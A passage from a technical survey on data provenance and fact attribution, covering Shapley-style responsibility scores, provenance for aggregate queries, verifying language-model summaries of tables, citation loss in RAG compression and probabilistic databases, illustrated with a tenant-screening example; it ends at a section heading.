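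Shapley's four conditions, or axioms, are that the shares add up to the whole, that interchangeable players get equal shares, that a player who adds nothing gets nothing, and that a player's share of two combined games is the sum of the shares in each. *Shapley Revisited* (Bienvenu, Figueira and Lafourcade, 2025) examines what these conditions mean when a yes/no answer is being divided. They judge only two of the four clearly desirable and call one nonsensical. The condition about combined games is the easiest to doubt, because the sum of two profits is still a profit, but the sum of two yeses, each counted as 1, is 2, which is not a yes/no answer.

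They also object that adding a seemingly unrelated fact can change how two others compare. Suppose a second broker lists Ana Ruiz, which makes the polynomial *ab* + *c* + *d*. The Shapley values become 5/12 for each broker's listing and 1/12 each for *a* and *b*. The first broker's share was four times the court's and is now five times, although neither source has changed anything.

Bienvenu and colleagues propose scoring a fact by the number and size of the minimal witnesses that contain it. In the version that *Responsibility Measures for Conjunctive Queries with Negation* (2026) calls MS-Shapley, each minimal witness is worth one point, split equally among its facts, so *c* gets 1 and *a* and *b* get 1/2 each. A second broker would get 1, and the other scores would stay the same.

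These scores are also Shapley values, but for a different game. Step 3 doesn't follow from step 2 because Shapley's theorem determines how to divide a quantity once someone has chosen it, and a yes/no answer allows more than one reasonable choice.

### Choosing which facts count as fixed

The scores also depend on how researchers split the store into endogenous facts, which share the responsibility for the answer, and exogenous facts, which they take as given. Meliou and colleagues leave this split to the application, or even to the user at query time. For instance, a user who suspects errors in the table of directors can make only the facts in that table endogenous.

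That is sensible for finding errors, but it gives a party to a dispute a lot of control. These are the Shapley values for *ab* + *c* under different choices:

| Fixed fact | *a* (court) | *b* (match) | *c* (broker) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| *a* | – | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| *b* | 1/2 | – | 1/2 |
| *c* | 0 | 0 | – |

Fixing *a* triples the matching company's share, and it is easy to defend because a court register is an official record. If the matching company does the calculation and fixes *b*, its own share drops to zero and the court's triples. Fixing *c* leaves nothing to divide, since the answer is already yes without the other facts.

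The scores also depend on how the tables are laid out. If the broker stores its listing as two rows and the query needs both, the polynomial becomes *ab* + *c*₁*c*₂ and every fact gets 1/4. The broker's total drops from 2/3 to 1/2, even though it told the landlord the same thing.

### Contribution is not fault

If the software matched the court's record to the wrong woman, *a* is true and *b* is false. The two facts must still tie on all four scores, because swapping *a* and *b* leaves *ab* + *c* unchanged and none of the scores takes the truth of a fact as an input. The tribunal would therefore charge the court £100 even though its record was correct.

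Probabilities do not break the tie. Karmakar, Monet and colleagues (2024), in *Expected Shapley-Like Scores of Boolean Functions*, study expected scores. One draws a store at random, keeping each fact with its own probability, scores the facts that are present, and averages over all possible draws. Say the match has a 60 per cent chance of being right and the other two facts are certain. In 60 per cent of draws the scores are the usual ones, and in the rest *b* is missing and *c* takes the whole share:

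- *c*: 0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.8
- *a* and *b*: 0.6 × 1/6 = 0.1 each

Only the match is in doubt, but the score for the court's record falls by just as much. Similarly, in an example from Karmakar and colleagues, two facts that the query needs together have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.8 but the same expected Shapley value, 0.216.

A shared error distorts the scores further. If the broker's listing came from the same court record and the same match, the finding depends on *ab* alone. The match would then have a Shapley value of 1/2 instead of 1/6 and would pass the counterfactual test.

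Fault also depends on who had a duty to check the fact and what they knew. *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (2014) reviews Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern's separate definitions of responsibility and blame, in which blame depends partly on what an agent knew. A lawyer could reasonably use Shapley values to decide which fact to investigate first, here the broker's listing. A tribunal that used them to set damages would skip the questions that normally decide liability.

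### Why exact scores are hard to compute

The counterfactual test takes one new query per fact. Computing a Shapley or Banzhaf value directly from its definition requires checking every subset of the other facts, which is about 537 million subsets per score when there are 30 facts. Livshits and colleagues worked out when a shortcut exists for yes/no queries that join tables without using any table twice. It exists if the query is hierarchical, meaning that for any two of its unknowns, if you compare the sets of tables in which they occur, either one set contains the other or the two share no tables.

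Take a query that looks for a name *n* in the court register that the software has matched to Ana Ruiz. There is one unknown, so the query is hierarchical and the computation takes polynomial time, which means that it grows manageably with the store. Now suppose the match goes through an electricity account:

Court(*n*), Match(*n*, *m*), Account(*m*, Ana Ruiz)

The name *n* occurs in the first two tables and the account holder *m* in the last two. The two pairs of tables overlap, but neither contains the other, so the query is not hierarchical. Computing exact Shapley values for such a query is generally as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula, which computer scientists regard as intractable. The same boundary between hierarchical and non-hierarchical queries applies to Banzhaf values.

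Responsibility is hard to compute for a different set of queries. Meliou and colleagues show that an ordinary database query can find all the causes of an answer, but that ranking them by responsibility is NP-hard for some joins. For a missing answer, where the candidate causes are facts that somebody could add, the ranking always takes polynomial time. The scores based on minimal witnesses also take polynomial time to compute for every union of joins.

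The hierarchical boundary also holds for sums and counts, because the Shapley value of a sum is the sum of the Shapley values of its parts. Livshits and colleagues illustrate this with a database of papers that have 40 citations in total. Alice is the sole author of two papers, with 18 and 2 citations, so she gets 20. Cathy wrote one paper alone, with 12 citations, and another with Bob and David, with 8. The three split those 8 equally, so Cathy gets 12 + 8/3, or 14⅔, and Bob and David get 2⅔ each. These scores are easier to interpret than shares of a yes answer because they are numbers of citations. There is no obvious way to include such amounts in responsibility.

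Earlier work gave a polynomial-time method for queries that return a maximum or minimum, but only when the query uses a single table. *Tractability Frontiers of the Shapley Value for Aggregate Conjunctive Queries* (2025) extends that work to averages and quantiles.

A fact's Shapley value can be estimated by sampling random orders of arrival and counting how often the fact is decisive. By a standard bound, about 18,400 orders are enough to estimate the value to within 0.01 with 95 per cent confidence. Livshits and colleagues prove that sampling can also keep the relative error small, because for a fixed join query a Shapley value is either zero or not extremely small. Their proof does not apply to Banzhaf values, which can shrink exponentially as the number of alternative derivations grows.

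### Compiling the provenance into a circuit

Deutch, Frost and colleagues (2021), in *Computing the Shapley Value of Facts in Query Answering*, compute exact values by a route that researchers had already used for probabilities:

1. ProvSQL records the answer's provenance as a circuit of "and" and "or" gates.
2. The software sets the fixed facts to true.
3. A program called a knowledge compiler rewrites the circuit so that the inputs of an "and" never share a fact and the inputs of an "or" are never true together.
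4. The software works through the gates, counting how many subsets of each size make the circuit true. The rewriting lets it get these counts by multiplying at an "and" and adding at an "or".
5. It does this once with the fact set to true and once with it set to false, and takes a weighted sum of the differences.

For *ab* + *c*, the rewritten circuit is "either *c* is true, or *c* is false and *a* and *b* are both true". With *c* true, the answer is yes for one subset of {*a*, *b*} of size 0, two of size 1 and one of size 2. With *c* false, it is yes only for the one subset of size 2. The differences for sizes 0, 1 and 2 are therefore 1, 2 and 0. The Shapley weights are 1/3, 1/6 and 1/3, so the Shapley value of *c* is 1/3 + 2/6 = 2/3, as before.

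The rewriting can fail because the new circuit may not fit in memory. Deutch and colleagues tested 40 queries across IMDB, a film database, and TPC-H, a standard benchmark of business queries. They obtained exact values for 99.96 per cent of the 95,636 IMDB answers, but for only 141 of the 167 TPC-H answers. Nearly all the failures occurred because compilation ran out of memory, on a machine with a terabyte of RAM. The method failed on every answer to TPC-H queries 5 and 7. With a limit of 2.5 seconds per answer, it still handled 98.67 per cent of the IMDB answers and 83.83 per cent of the TPC-H answers.

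For the remaining answers, Deutch and colleagues offer a heuristic that ranks the facts, usually within milliseconds, without computing their Shapley values. Its rankings were close to perfect on average, but they could be checked only where the exact method had succeeded, and the heuristic is meant for the other cases. It can also badly misrank facts. In the paper's example of flight routes from the United States to France, it gives 0 to the one direct flight, which has the highest Shapley value. When *ab* + *c* is encoded the same way, the heuristic gives 1/27 each to *a* and *b* and 0 to *c*, the broker's listing, which it therefore ranks last.

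Karmakar and colleagues later reran the eight TPC-H queries, without the earlier cap on the number of answers, and every one succeeded. These are their total times in seconds, over all answers and all relevant facts, for three of the queries:

| Query | Answers | Compilation | Shapley | Expected Shapley | Expected Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11,620 | 1.226 | 0.762 | 1.758 | 0.468 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.044 | 0.766 | 40.910 | 0.191 |
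| 7 | 4 | 0.017 | 0.269 | 9.381 | 0.085 |

The experiments ran on a desktop computer with 64 gigabytes of memory, so better hardware doesn't explain the improvement. The software uses the structure of the circuit directly and never had to call an external knowledge compiler. The earlier failures on queries 5 and 7 were therefore due to limits in the tools rather than the queries. Expected Shapley values still require the most computation, because the algorithm has to track the size of the random store as well as the size of each subset within it.

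Both teams had removed sums, averages and other aggregates from the TPC-H queries before testing them. *Advancing Fact Attribution for Query Answering* (2025) restores some of them. It tests new Shapley and Banzhaf algorithms on 301 queries, in versions with and without aggregates such as sums, counts and maximums.

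## Answers that count, add up or summarise many facts

Suppose the landlord also refuses anyone whose recorded debts total more than £700. Another applicant, Daniel Moss, has three debts on record: *d*₁ for £400, *d*₂ for £250 and *d*₃ for £350. They total £1,000, so the assistant recommends a refusal. Finding that total takes an aggregate query, which is one that adds up a column, counts rows or finds a maximum. A provenance polynomial cannot record how the result of an aggregate query depends on the stored facts.

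### Why a polynomial cannot annotate a total

The polynomial attached to a row shows which facts keep that row in the answer. Deleting facts can remove the row but can't change its contents. But if a creditor withdraws *d*₂, Daniel's total changes, so the row "£1,000" should be replaced by the row "£750", which the original answer didn't contain.

Amsterdamer, Deutch and Tannen (2011), in *Provenance for Aggregate Queries*, prove that no choice of polynomials gets round this. Their proof uses a table with two numbers, 10 with the annotation *x* and 20 with the annotation *y*, and a query for the larger one:

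1. Without the 20, the answer would be 10. The annotated result must therefore include a row "10", with some polynomial *p* in *x* and *y*.
2. When *x* is present and *y* is absent, *p* has to be true.
3. When both are present, the answer is 20, so *p* has to be false.
4. A polynomial contains only additions and multiplications, so an extra fact can never turn it from true to false.

The same holds for sums. Allowing "not" would remove the contradiction, because the result could then list every possible total with its condition: £1,000 if all three debts are present, £750 if *d*₁ and *d*₃ are present and *d*₂ is not, and so on. Three debts need seven rows, and thirty could need more than a billion.

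### Pairing each amount with its annotation

Amsterdamer and colleagues instead put the provenance inside the value. Daniel's total becomes

*d*₁ ⊗ 400 + *d*₂ ⊗ 250 + *d*₃ ⊗ 350

where ⊗ pairs an amount with the annotation that controls it. Setting *d*₂ to 0 and the others to 1 gives 400 + 0 + 350 = 750. If the store holds the third debt twice by mistake, *d*₃ is 2 and the total is £1,350. The expression has one term per debt, and Amsterdamer and colleagues prove that substituting into it gives the same total as changing the table and rerunning the query.

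Expressions like this form a semimodule, a set of values that one can add together and multiply by the elements of a semiring. It resembles a vector space in which the annotations are the scalars, but it needs no subtraction or division. If *k* and *l* are annotations and *v* and *w* are values, the laws are:

- *k*(*v* + *w*) = *kv* + *kw*, and *k*0 = 0.
- (*k* + *l*)*v* = *kv* + *lv*, and 0*v* = 0.
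- (*kl*)*v* = *k*(*lv*), and 1*v* = *v*.

The construction also covers maximums and minimums, because values can be combined by taking the larger or the smaller instead of by summing them. In one of the paper's examples, a table has secret salaries of 20 and 30 and a public salary of 10. The maximum simplifies to "secret ⊗ 30 + public ⊗ 10", where "+" means "take the larger". A reader with clearance gets 30 from this expression, and a reader without it gets 10.

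An annotation can itself be a polynomial. Ana Ruiz's judgment reaches the assistant through both the court and the broker, so a total of her debts would contain the term (*ab* + *c*) ⊗ 900. When all three facts are present, *ab* + *c* equals 2, so the total counts the £900 debt as £1,800. The query could remove duplicate rows before adding, but it would then also merge two separate debts of £900 each.

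Replacing the counts with true and false would not solve this. Since "true or true" is just "true", the second law gives

true ⊗ 250 + true ⊗ 250 = (true or true) ⊗ 250 = true ⊗ 250

and £500 becomes equal to £250. Maximums survive this, because the larger of 250 and 250 is 250, but sums require annotations that can count.

### Comparing the total with a threshold

The refusal depends on whether the total exceeds £700:

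| Debts in the store | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *d*₁, *d*₂, *d*₃ | £1,000 | refusal |
| *d*₁, *d*₃ | £750 | refusal |
| *d*₁, *d*₂ | £650 | no refusal |
| *d*₂, *d*₃ | £600 | no refusal |
| any one debt | £400 or less | no refusal |

All three debts are in the lineage, but the only minimal witness for the refusal is {*d*₁, *d*₃}. The refusal still holds without *d*₂, because the remaining debts total £750. It no longer holds if *d*₁ is deleted, which leaves £600, or if *d*₃ is deleted.

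The Shapley values also depend on whether the question is about the total or the refusal. For the total, they are £400, £250 and £350. *Tractability Frontiers of the Shapley Value for Aggregate Conjunctive Queries* gives a reason to use Shapley values: they add up to the result, so a reader can tell whether a share is large. For the refusal, they are 1/2, 0 and 1/2, so the second debt has no share in the refusal even though it makes up a quarter of the total.

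Daniel would still be unwise to ignore *d*₂, because a record can give the wrong amount for a real debt, and witnesses cover only the removal of whole facts. To bring the total down to £700, he would have to show that the other records overstate his debts by £300 if *d*₂ is in the store, but only by £50 if it isn't. The semimodule expression handles such corrections, because an auditor can change the amounts in it as well as the annotations.

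A query that goes on to use the result of an aggregate, for instance by comparing it with £700, involves nested aggregation. The comparison has no truth value while *d*₁, *d*₂ and *d*₃ are only symbols. Amsterdamer and colleagues therefore keep the whole comparison as a new symbol in the refusal's annotation:

[*d*₁ ⊗ 400 + *d*₂ ⊗ 250 + *d*₃ ⊗ 350 > 700]

Replacing the annotations with numbers of copies turns the comparison into ordinary arithmetic. For many other semirings, the symbol stays unevaluated, so it yields no witness or probability. In *ProvSQL*, Sen and colleagues wrote that nested aggregation had "no clear semantics" for arbitrary semirings, meaning that nobody had settled what its provenance should be.

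Sen, Karmakar and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance of HAVING Queries in Semirings with Monus*, have since proposed an answer. They consider every non-empty selection of the rows and keep those that pass the comparison. For each one, they multiply the annotations of the rows present by 1 ⊖ (the sum of the annotations of the rows absent), where ⊖ is the subtraction used earlier for missing facts. Then they add up the results. Daniel's refusal gets

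*d*₁*d*₃(1 ⊖ *d*₂) + *d*₁*d*₂*d*₃

If the annotations are true or false, this means "*d*₁ and *d*₃, with or without *d*₂", which is the minimal witness.

For other semirings, the provenance can depend on how a programmer writes the query. For example, a query can find applicants with at least two debts by counting, or by joining the table of debts to itself and looking for two different rows. Sen and colleagues prove that the two methods give the same provenance if the semiring obeys absorption and its multiplication distributes over ⊖, and they give counterexamples where one of these conditions fails. Provenance polynomials meet neither condition. Where the two methods give different provenance, they adopt their own definition because software can implement it. This is a sensible engineering choice, but it doesn't show that the other method is wrong. Their definition excludes queries that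 aggregate an aggregate, such as the average of all applicants' total debts.

### Checking a model's summary of a table

Some databases can also pass thousands of rows to a language model and ask for a prose summary. The model may write that most reviews of a restaurant are positive, but no expression shows how that sentence depends on the reviews. Evergreen, a system from Lee and colleagues, reconstructs the missing computation. It first has a model split the summary into separate claims. It then turns the claims into queries and has a model judge the rows. Finally, a query engine counts or ranks the judgements and returns a verdict with citations.

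The type of claim determines which rows a full explanation has to cite:

| Type and example | Citations if true | Citations if false |
|---|---|---|
| Some: some reviewers enjoy the chicken salad | one review that praises it | every review |
| All: the agent apologises in every conversation | every conversation | one without an apology |
| At least *k*: at least five vegetarians enjoyed the burgers | five such reviews | every review, with fewer than five that qualify |
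| Majority: most reviews are positive | enough positive reviews to make a majority | every review, with too few positive ones |
| Ranked first: one airline has the most booking complaints | enough of its complaints to beat each rival, and all the rivals' conversations | the same comparisons, with a rival ahead |

Claims can also be nested, as in "every McDonald's branch has at least two complaints about service." Evergreen confirms this claim by citing two complaints per branch, or refutes it by citing the reviews of one branch that has fewer.

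Daniel's refusal is like an "at least" claim, because two debts are enough to prove that he owes more than £700. Proving that he owes no more than £700 would require every debt on record.

Judging rows takes a lot of computation, so Evergreen stops as soon as it can. It can confirm a claim about "some" reviewers after finding one example, and a claim about "at least five" after finding five. It rejects the second claim early if too few rows remain to reach five. For both kinds of claim, it starts with the rows that look most relevant.

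For most other claims, Evergreen reads rows in random order and estimates the share that meets the condition. An ordinary 95 per cent confidence interval is valid only for a sample size chosen in advance. Recalculating it after every row and stopping when it looks conclusive leads to errors more than 5 per cent of the time. Evergreen instead uses a confidence sequence, which gives an interval for every sample size, with at least a 95 per cent probability that all of them contain the true share. It can therefore check the interval after every row and stop once the result is clear. For a claim about a majority, for example, it can stop once the whole interval lies above one half.

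"All" claims are harder to settle this way, because one unread row could refute them. In the tests, Evergreen accepted such a claim once the lower end of the interval reached 95 per cent. One test claim was that none of a restaurant's 1,609 reviews mentioned vegan options. A lower bound of 95 per cent would still allow up to 80 of those reviews to mention them.

The rows that Evergreen cites from a sample are only part of the evidence for the claim. The rest is statistical, and to assess it the reader needs to know how many rows the system read, how it chose them and what tolerance it allowed. The 95 per cent guarantee accounts for sampling error, but not for rows that the model misread.

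### How well the checking works

Lee and colleagues' benchmark has 32 claims, half of them false, about three sets of restaurant reviews and three sets of customer-support conversations. These are the best results for each rival method, alongside results for three versions of Evergreen. F1 here measures how well a method catches the false claims.

| Method | Model | F1 | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
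| One prompt with as many rows as fit | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.81 | $0.95 |
| An agent that searches the rows | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.76 | $2.84 |
| An agent that writes its own programs | Claude Opus 4.6 with Sonnet 4.6 | 0.83 | $1.29 |
| Evergreen without shortcuts | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.94 | $15.88 |
| Evergreen | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.94 | $5.05 |
| Evergreen | Qwen3-VL | 0.87 | $0.18 |

The single prompt missed a review praising the chicken salad because the review was beyond the model's input limit. The searching agent found relevant rows but guessed at quantities from what it had read. Evergreen counts with a query engine, which is probably why it did better with a weaker model. Checking a summary with 20 claims would still cost about $100 with Opus, or under $4 with Qwen.

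The verdicts treated as correct came from a version of Evergreen itself, with handwritten queries and a majority vote of three stronger models on each row. That may favour Evergreen over methods that work differently. Lee and colleagues had little choice, since checking a claim about all reviews by hand can mean reading over a thousand of them. One of the researchers labelled 104 of the row judgements without seeing the models' labels, and agreed with the models on 98.1 per cent of them.

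Errors in single rows matter most for exact counts and close rankings, which remained difficult even for Opus. Such errors also affected the vegan claim, which was true. With a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, Evergreen got the claim right when it read a sample of the reviews but wrong when it read them all, because the extra reviews gave the model more chances to report a mention that wasn't there. Of the judgements on rows that Evergreen cited, 94 per cent were correct with Opus and 82 per cent with Haiku.

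### Whether ten thousand facts can explain anything

A person learns very little about an answer from a list of ten thousand facts. In *Approximate Summaries for Why and Why-not Provenance*, Lee, Ludäscher and Glavic (2020) accept that provenance can be too large to use, especially for missing answers. They instead describe many facts with one pattern, and find the patterns by sampling.

Minimal witnesses shorten the list only for some questions. They cut the list of debts behind Daniel's refusal from three to two. But the only witness for the exact total of ten thousand debts is the complete list. Showing that most of ten thousand reviews are positive takes 5,001 citations. If 6,000 are positive, the software can choose those 5,001 in an enormous number of ways, so readers can't infer anything from a review's absence from the list.

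Grouping is more useful to a human reader. *Explaining Natural Language Query Results* (2020) describes software that replaces individual names with counts, such as the number of authors at each institution, and replaces numbers with their range. A range of £20 to £90,000 might expose a misplaced decimal point that nobody would notice in the full list, but it wouldn't tell Daniel which of his debts to contest. *Advancing Fact Attribution for Query Answering* uses a different kind of grouping that preserves that information. It treats facts as interchangeable if they play the same role in the provenance, as *d*₁ and *d*₃ do in the refusal. Such facts have equal Shapley values, so one score can stand for the whole group.

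*Putting Things into Context* (2021) looks for explanations in tables that the query did not use. These explanations may help a reader understand a surprising total, but deleting the facts in those tables would not change the total, so the explanations are a poor guide to which facts need correcting.

An auditor can sample the facts to estimate how many are wrong, but the sample will probably miss a rare error. If one of ten thousand facts is false, a random sample of 100 has a 1 per cent chance of including it.

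So the objection is right about what to show people, but it is a weaker argument against keeping the full record, because nobody has to read the record to use it. An auditor can run the deletion test on a sum of ten thousand terms, just as they can on a short polynomial.

### What is lost when a system shortens its sources

Many RAG systems shorten the passages they retrieve before passing them to the answering model. Some select whole sentences, which can keep a link to the original. Others have a model write a summary, and the answering model may then cite the summary. In a study by Mody (2026), *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, one system answered 34 when asked how many state parks Virginia has. It cited a document that gave the same number, but that document was a summary written by another model, with no link to a source.

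Mody calls it attribution laundering when agreement with such a summary passes for support from the original sources. To measure it, Mody scored the same citations twice, once against the text that the answering model saw and once against the retrieved sources. Precision is the share of citations that help to support the sentence they accompany. The study used 944 general-knowledge questions and 976 questions about research papers:

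| What the answering model read | General questions: text seen | General questions: sources | Research papers: text seen | Research papers: sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| full passages | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| selected sentences | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| written summaries | 0.86 | 0.12 | 0.55 | 0.06 |

On the general questions, an evaluator that looked only at the summaries would have rated this system's citations much higher than those of a system with the full passages.

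The figures are low partly because of how the test worked. The summaries had no source links, so Mody's software had to search for a source for each one. It compared each summary with the ten source sentences that shared the most wording with it, and accepted a sentence only if it supported the whole summary by itself. If a summary said that Ana Ruiz has an unpaid judgment, based on the court's record and the match, the test would reject both facts because neither supports the statement alone. The same model both found the sources and scored the citations, and nobody checked its judgements against human ones. A second model, tried on 200 questions, found similar gaps. This makes an error peculiar to the first model less likely, but the test could still have missed sources that exist.

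Selecting sentences avoids the search because each sentence keeps its identifier, but it makes the answers less accurate. On the general questions, the score for correct answers fell from 0.34 with the full passages to 0.26 when the system kept about a quarter of the text, and to 0.15 when it kept 6 per cent.

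## Answers drawn from uncertain facts

Software that matches names or extracts facts from text usually gives each result a confidence score. A probabilistic database stores this confidence as the probability that each fact is true. In the simplest kind, the facts are independent, so learning that one fact is true doesn't change the probability of any other.

### The probability of an answer

Suppose the court's record (*a*) has a probability of 0.9, since the debtor may have paid recently. The match (*b*) has 0.6 and the broker's listing (*c*) has 0.5. Any selection of the three facts could be the true ones, which gives eight possible worlds. To get a world's probability, multiply the probabilities of the facts that are true in it by one minus the probability of each fact that is false. The finding against Ana Ruiz holds in five worlds:

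| True facts | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| *a*, *b*, *c* | 0.9 · 0.6 · 0.5 | 0.27 |
| *a*, *b* | 0.9 · 0.6 · 0.5 | 0.27 |
| *a*, *c* | 0.9 · 0.4 · 0.5 | 0.18 |
| *b*, *c* | 0.1 · 0.6 · 0.5 | 0.03 |
| *c* | 0.1 · 0.4 · 0.5 | 0.02 |

The total is 0.77. The worlds counted are exactly those in which the finding's Boolean provenance, "(*a* and *b*) or *c*", is true. Sen and colleagues prove that for every query without aggregates, the probability of an answer is the probability that its Boolean provenance is true. The database can therefore run the query once and compute the probability from the provenance, instead of running the query on every possible world.

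### Derivations that share a fact

Substituting the probabilities into the polynomial *ab* + *c* gives 0.54 + 0.5 = 1.04, which can't be a probability. The sum double-counts the worlds where both derivations hold. Those worlds have a total probability of 0.54 · 0.5 = 0.27, and subtracting it gives 0.77. This correction works only because the two derivations share no facts.

Now leave the broker out and suppose that a second matching program also links the court's record to Ana Ruiz. Call this match *e* and give it a probability of 0.5. The polynomial is *ab* + *ae*, and the two derivations have probabilities of 0.54 and 0.45. Treating them as independent gives

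1 − (1 − 0.54)(1 − 0.45) = 0.747

But both derivations need *a*, so they fail together if the court's record is wrong. The correct probability is that of *a* multiplied by the probability that at least one match is right:

0.9 · (1 − 0.4 · 0.5) = 0.72

The error is small here, but it shows why a query engine can't carry probabilities as annotations. Combining alternatives by *x* + *y* − *xy* breaks the law *x*(*y* + *z*) = *xy* + *xz*, which every semiring must satisfy. An engine could therefore get 0.72 or 0.747 from the same facts, depending on how it arranged the query. The engine should instead carry the Boolean provenance and compute the probability at the end.

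Facts can also exclude each other. Suppose Ana applies together with her sister Alicia, and the software gives a probability of 0.6 that the debtor is Ana and 0.3 that the debtor is Alicia. The debtor can't be both, so the probability that the judgment is against one of the sisters is 0.9 · (0.6 + 0.3) = 0.81. Treating the matches as independent gives 0.648, which is too low. Block-independent databases handle this by putting facts into groups in which at most one fact can be true.

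### Sources that copy each other

Copying causes larger errors. If the broker built its listing from the court's record and the same match, the finding depends on *a* and *b* alone, so its probability is 0.54 instead of 0.77. Treating five such brokers as independent sources, each with a probability of 0.5, would give 0.99, although the correct figure would still be 0.54.

ProvSQL can represent the copying, because it lets a user replace a fact's identifier with any Boolean function of other facts. An auditor who knows that the broker copied can replace *c* with "*a* and *b*". An auditor who only suspects it can add a fact *k*, meaning "the broker copied", and a fact *d* for an independent listing, and replace *c* with

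(*k* and *a* and *b*) or (not *k* and *d*)

If *k* and *d* each have a probability of 0.5, the result is 0.655, halfway between 0.54 and 0.77. Van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025) note in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* that extra facts can in principle express any dependence, but that benchmark programs generally don't contain them.

Somebody has to find out about the copying first. If nobody knows how the broker's listing relates to the court's record and the match, the probability of the finding could be anything from 0.54 to 1. A landlord who sees only "0.77" can't tell that the figure depends on an assumption about how the broker works.

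### Computing the probability exactly

If every fact has a probability of one half, all worlds are equally likely, and the probability of an answer is the share of worlds in which it holds. For *ab* + *c* that share is 5/8. Computing a probability is therefore #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. The same counting problem makes exact Shapley values hard to compute.

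Nilesh Dalvi and Dan Suciu worked out which queries avoid the difficulty. For joins that use no table twice, these are the hierarchical ones, as with Shapley values. Amarilli and Capelli explain that software can rewrite the Boolean provenance of a hierarchical query so that each fact occurs only once. For instance, *ab* + *ae* becomes *a*(*b* + *e*), the form used to calculate 0.72 above.

The query that matches court records to Ana Ruiz through electricity accounts isn't hierarchical. With two court records and two accounts, its provenance might be

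*a*₁*m*₁*u*₁ + *a*₁*m*₂*u*₂ + *a*₂*m*₃*u*₂

where *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the court records, *u*₁ and *u*₂ are the accounts, and the *m*s are matches between them. Taking out *a*₁ as a common factor leaves *u*₂ in two places, and taking out *u*₂ leaves *a*₁ in two places. This example is still small enough to solve by hand, but such overlaps multiply as the tables grow.

Dalvi and Suciu later extended their result to unions of joins, showing that every such query is either solvable in polynomial time or #P-hard. Their method for the polynomial-time queries computes the probability without using provenance. In 2024 researchers still didn't know whether the provenance of every polynomial-time query fits into a compact circuit that makes the probability easy to compute. An auditor who had only the provenance might therefore have no quick way to check an exact probability that the database computed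 quickly.

For provenance in general, ProvSQL tries three methods in order:

1. It checks whether each fact occurs only once. If so, the calculation takes time proportional to the size of the provenance.
2. Otherwise, it tries to divide the provenance into small overlapping pieces, from which it can build a circuit that is easy to evaluate.
3. If that fails, it passes the provenance to a knowledge compiler, which always produces such a circuit if it finishes, but the circuit may be exponentially large.

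The compiled circuit has the same form as the one for Shapley values, so the software can again multiply at each "and" and add at each "or". For *ab* + *c* this gives 0.5 + 0.5 · 0.9 · 0.6 = 0.77, where the second 0.5 is the probability that *c* is false. An auditor who doubts a probability can change it and re-evaluate the same circuit.

### Estimating the probability by sampling

When compilation fails, software can draw worlds at random and count how often the answer holds. As with Shapley values, about 18,400 draws give a close estimate. But this works badly for rare answers, since one with a probability of one in a million will probably not appear in any draw.

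The Karp–Luby method avoids this problem by starting from the derivations. For *ab* + *c* it works as follows:

1. Add up the probabilities of the derivations, which gives the impossible 1.04.
2. Pick a derivation at random, in proportion to its probability. Make its facts true and draw the other facts as usual.
3. Count the draw only if no earlier derivation on the list also holds.
4. Multiply 1.04 by the share of draws that counted.

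That share approaches 0.74, and 1.04 · 0.74 is 0.77. Every draw contains at least one derivation, so the method also works for rare answers. According to Amarilli and Capelli, it keeps the relative error small in polynomial time for any fixed union of joins, including the #P-hard ones.

### Expected totals and uncertain refusals

Sen and colleagues exclude aggregates from their theorem because the result of an aggregate query is itself a value that depends on the facts. Daniel Moss's total is £1,000 in some worlds and £750 in others, so it has a distribution of values. ProvSQL can compute the expected value of such a distribution for counts, sums, minimums and maximums.

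Suppose Daniel's debts of £400, £250 and £350 have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. The expected total is

0.9 · 400 + 0.8 · 250 + 0.5 · 350 = £735

Daniel's expected total of £735 is above the landlord's limit of £700, though no combination of his debts adds up to £735. His actual total exceeds the limit only if the £400 and £350 debts are both real, which has probability 0.9 · 0.5 = 0.45. An assistant that compared the expected total with the limit would therefore refuse Daniel, even though he is more likely than not to be within it. For a decision with a threshold, the assistant needs the probability of crossing it, which it can compute from the minimal witness for the refusal.

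### Reasoning over a neural network's output

Researchers call a system neurosymbolic if it feeds a neural network's output to a logic program. *Scallop* keeps the rules of the program separate from the treatment of uncertainty. The programmer writes the rules once and then chooses one of 18 built-in provenance structures, each with its own definitions of "and", "or" and "not". Four of the available choices give these results for Ana Ruiz:

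| Structure | How it combines probabilities | *ab* + *c* | *ab* + *ae* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min | smallest for "and", largest for "or" | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Add-multiply | product for "and", sum for "or", capped at 1 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Top 1 proof | keeps the most likely derivation | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Top 2 proofs | keeps the two most likely derivations | 0.77 | 0.72 |

The top-*k* structures keep at most *k* proofs, or derivations, for each conclusion and compute the exact probability that at least one of them holds. The max-min result isn't a true probability, but it takes very little computation and still favours strong evidence over weak.

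Speed matters because the system has to repeat this reasoning throughout the network's training. For a task that adds up four handwritten digits, one pass through the training data took 77 seconds with *k* = 3 and 4,329 seconds with *k* = 10. The Scallop paper recommends 3 as usually a good choice, but even *k* = 1 can work very well. In a simplified Pac-Man game, a Scallop program with that setting succeeded in 99.4 per cent of games after 50 training games, while a purely neural system reached 84.9 per cent after 50,000. The Scallop program had an advantage because its code included the rules of the game.

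Biberstein and colleagues made such programs faster with Lobster, which runs the logic on a graphics processor. Across eight applications, Lobster was on average 5.3 times as fast as Scallop. Training time on Pathfinder, the task with the dashed lines, fell only from 41 hours to 32, while predicting how RNA molecules fold was often about a hundred times faster. Because Lobster's design requires a fixed amount of memory for each fact's provenance, it supports only the top proof (*k* = 1), with at most 300 facts. Biberstein and colleagues find this sufficient for most practical applications.

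### Whether a shortened record is fit for audit

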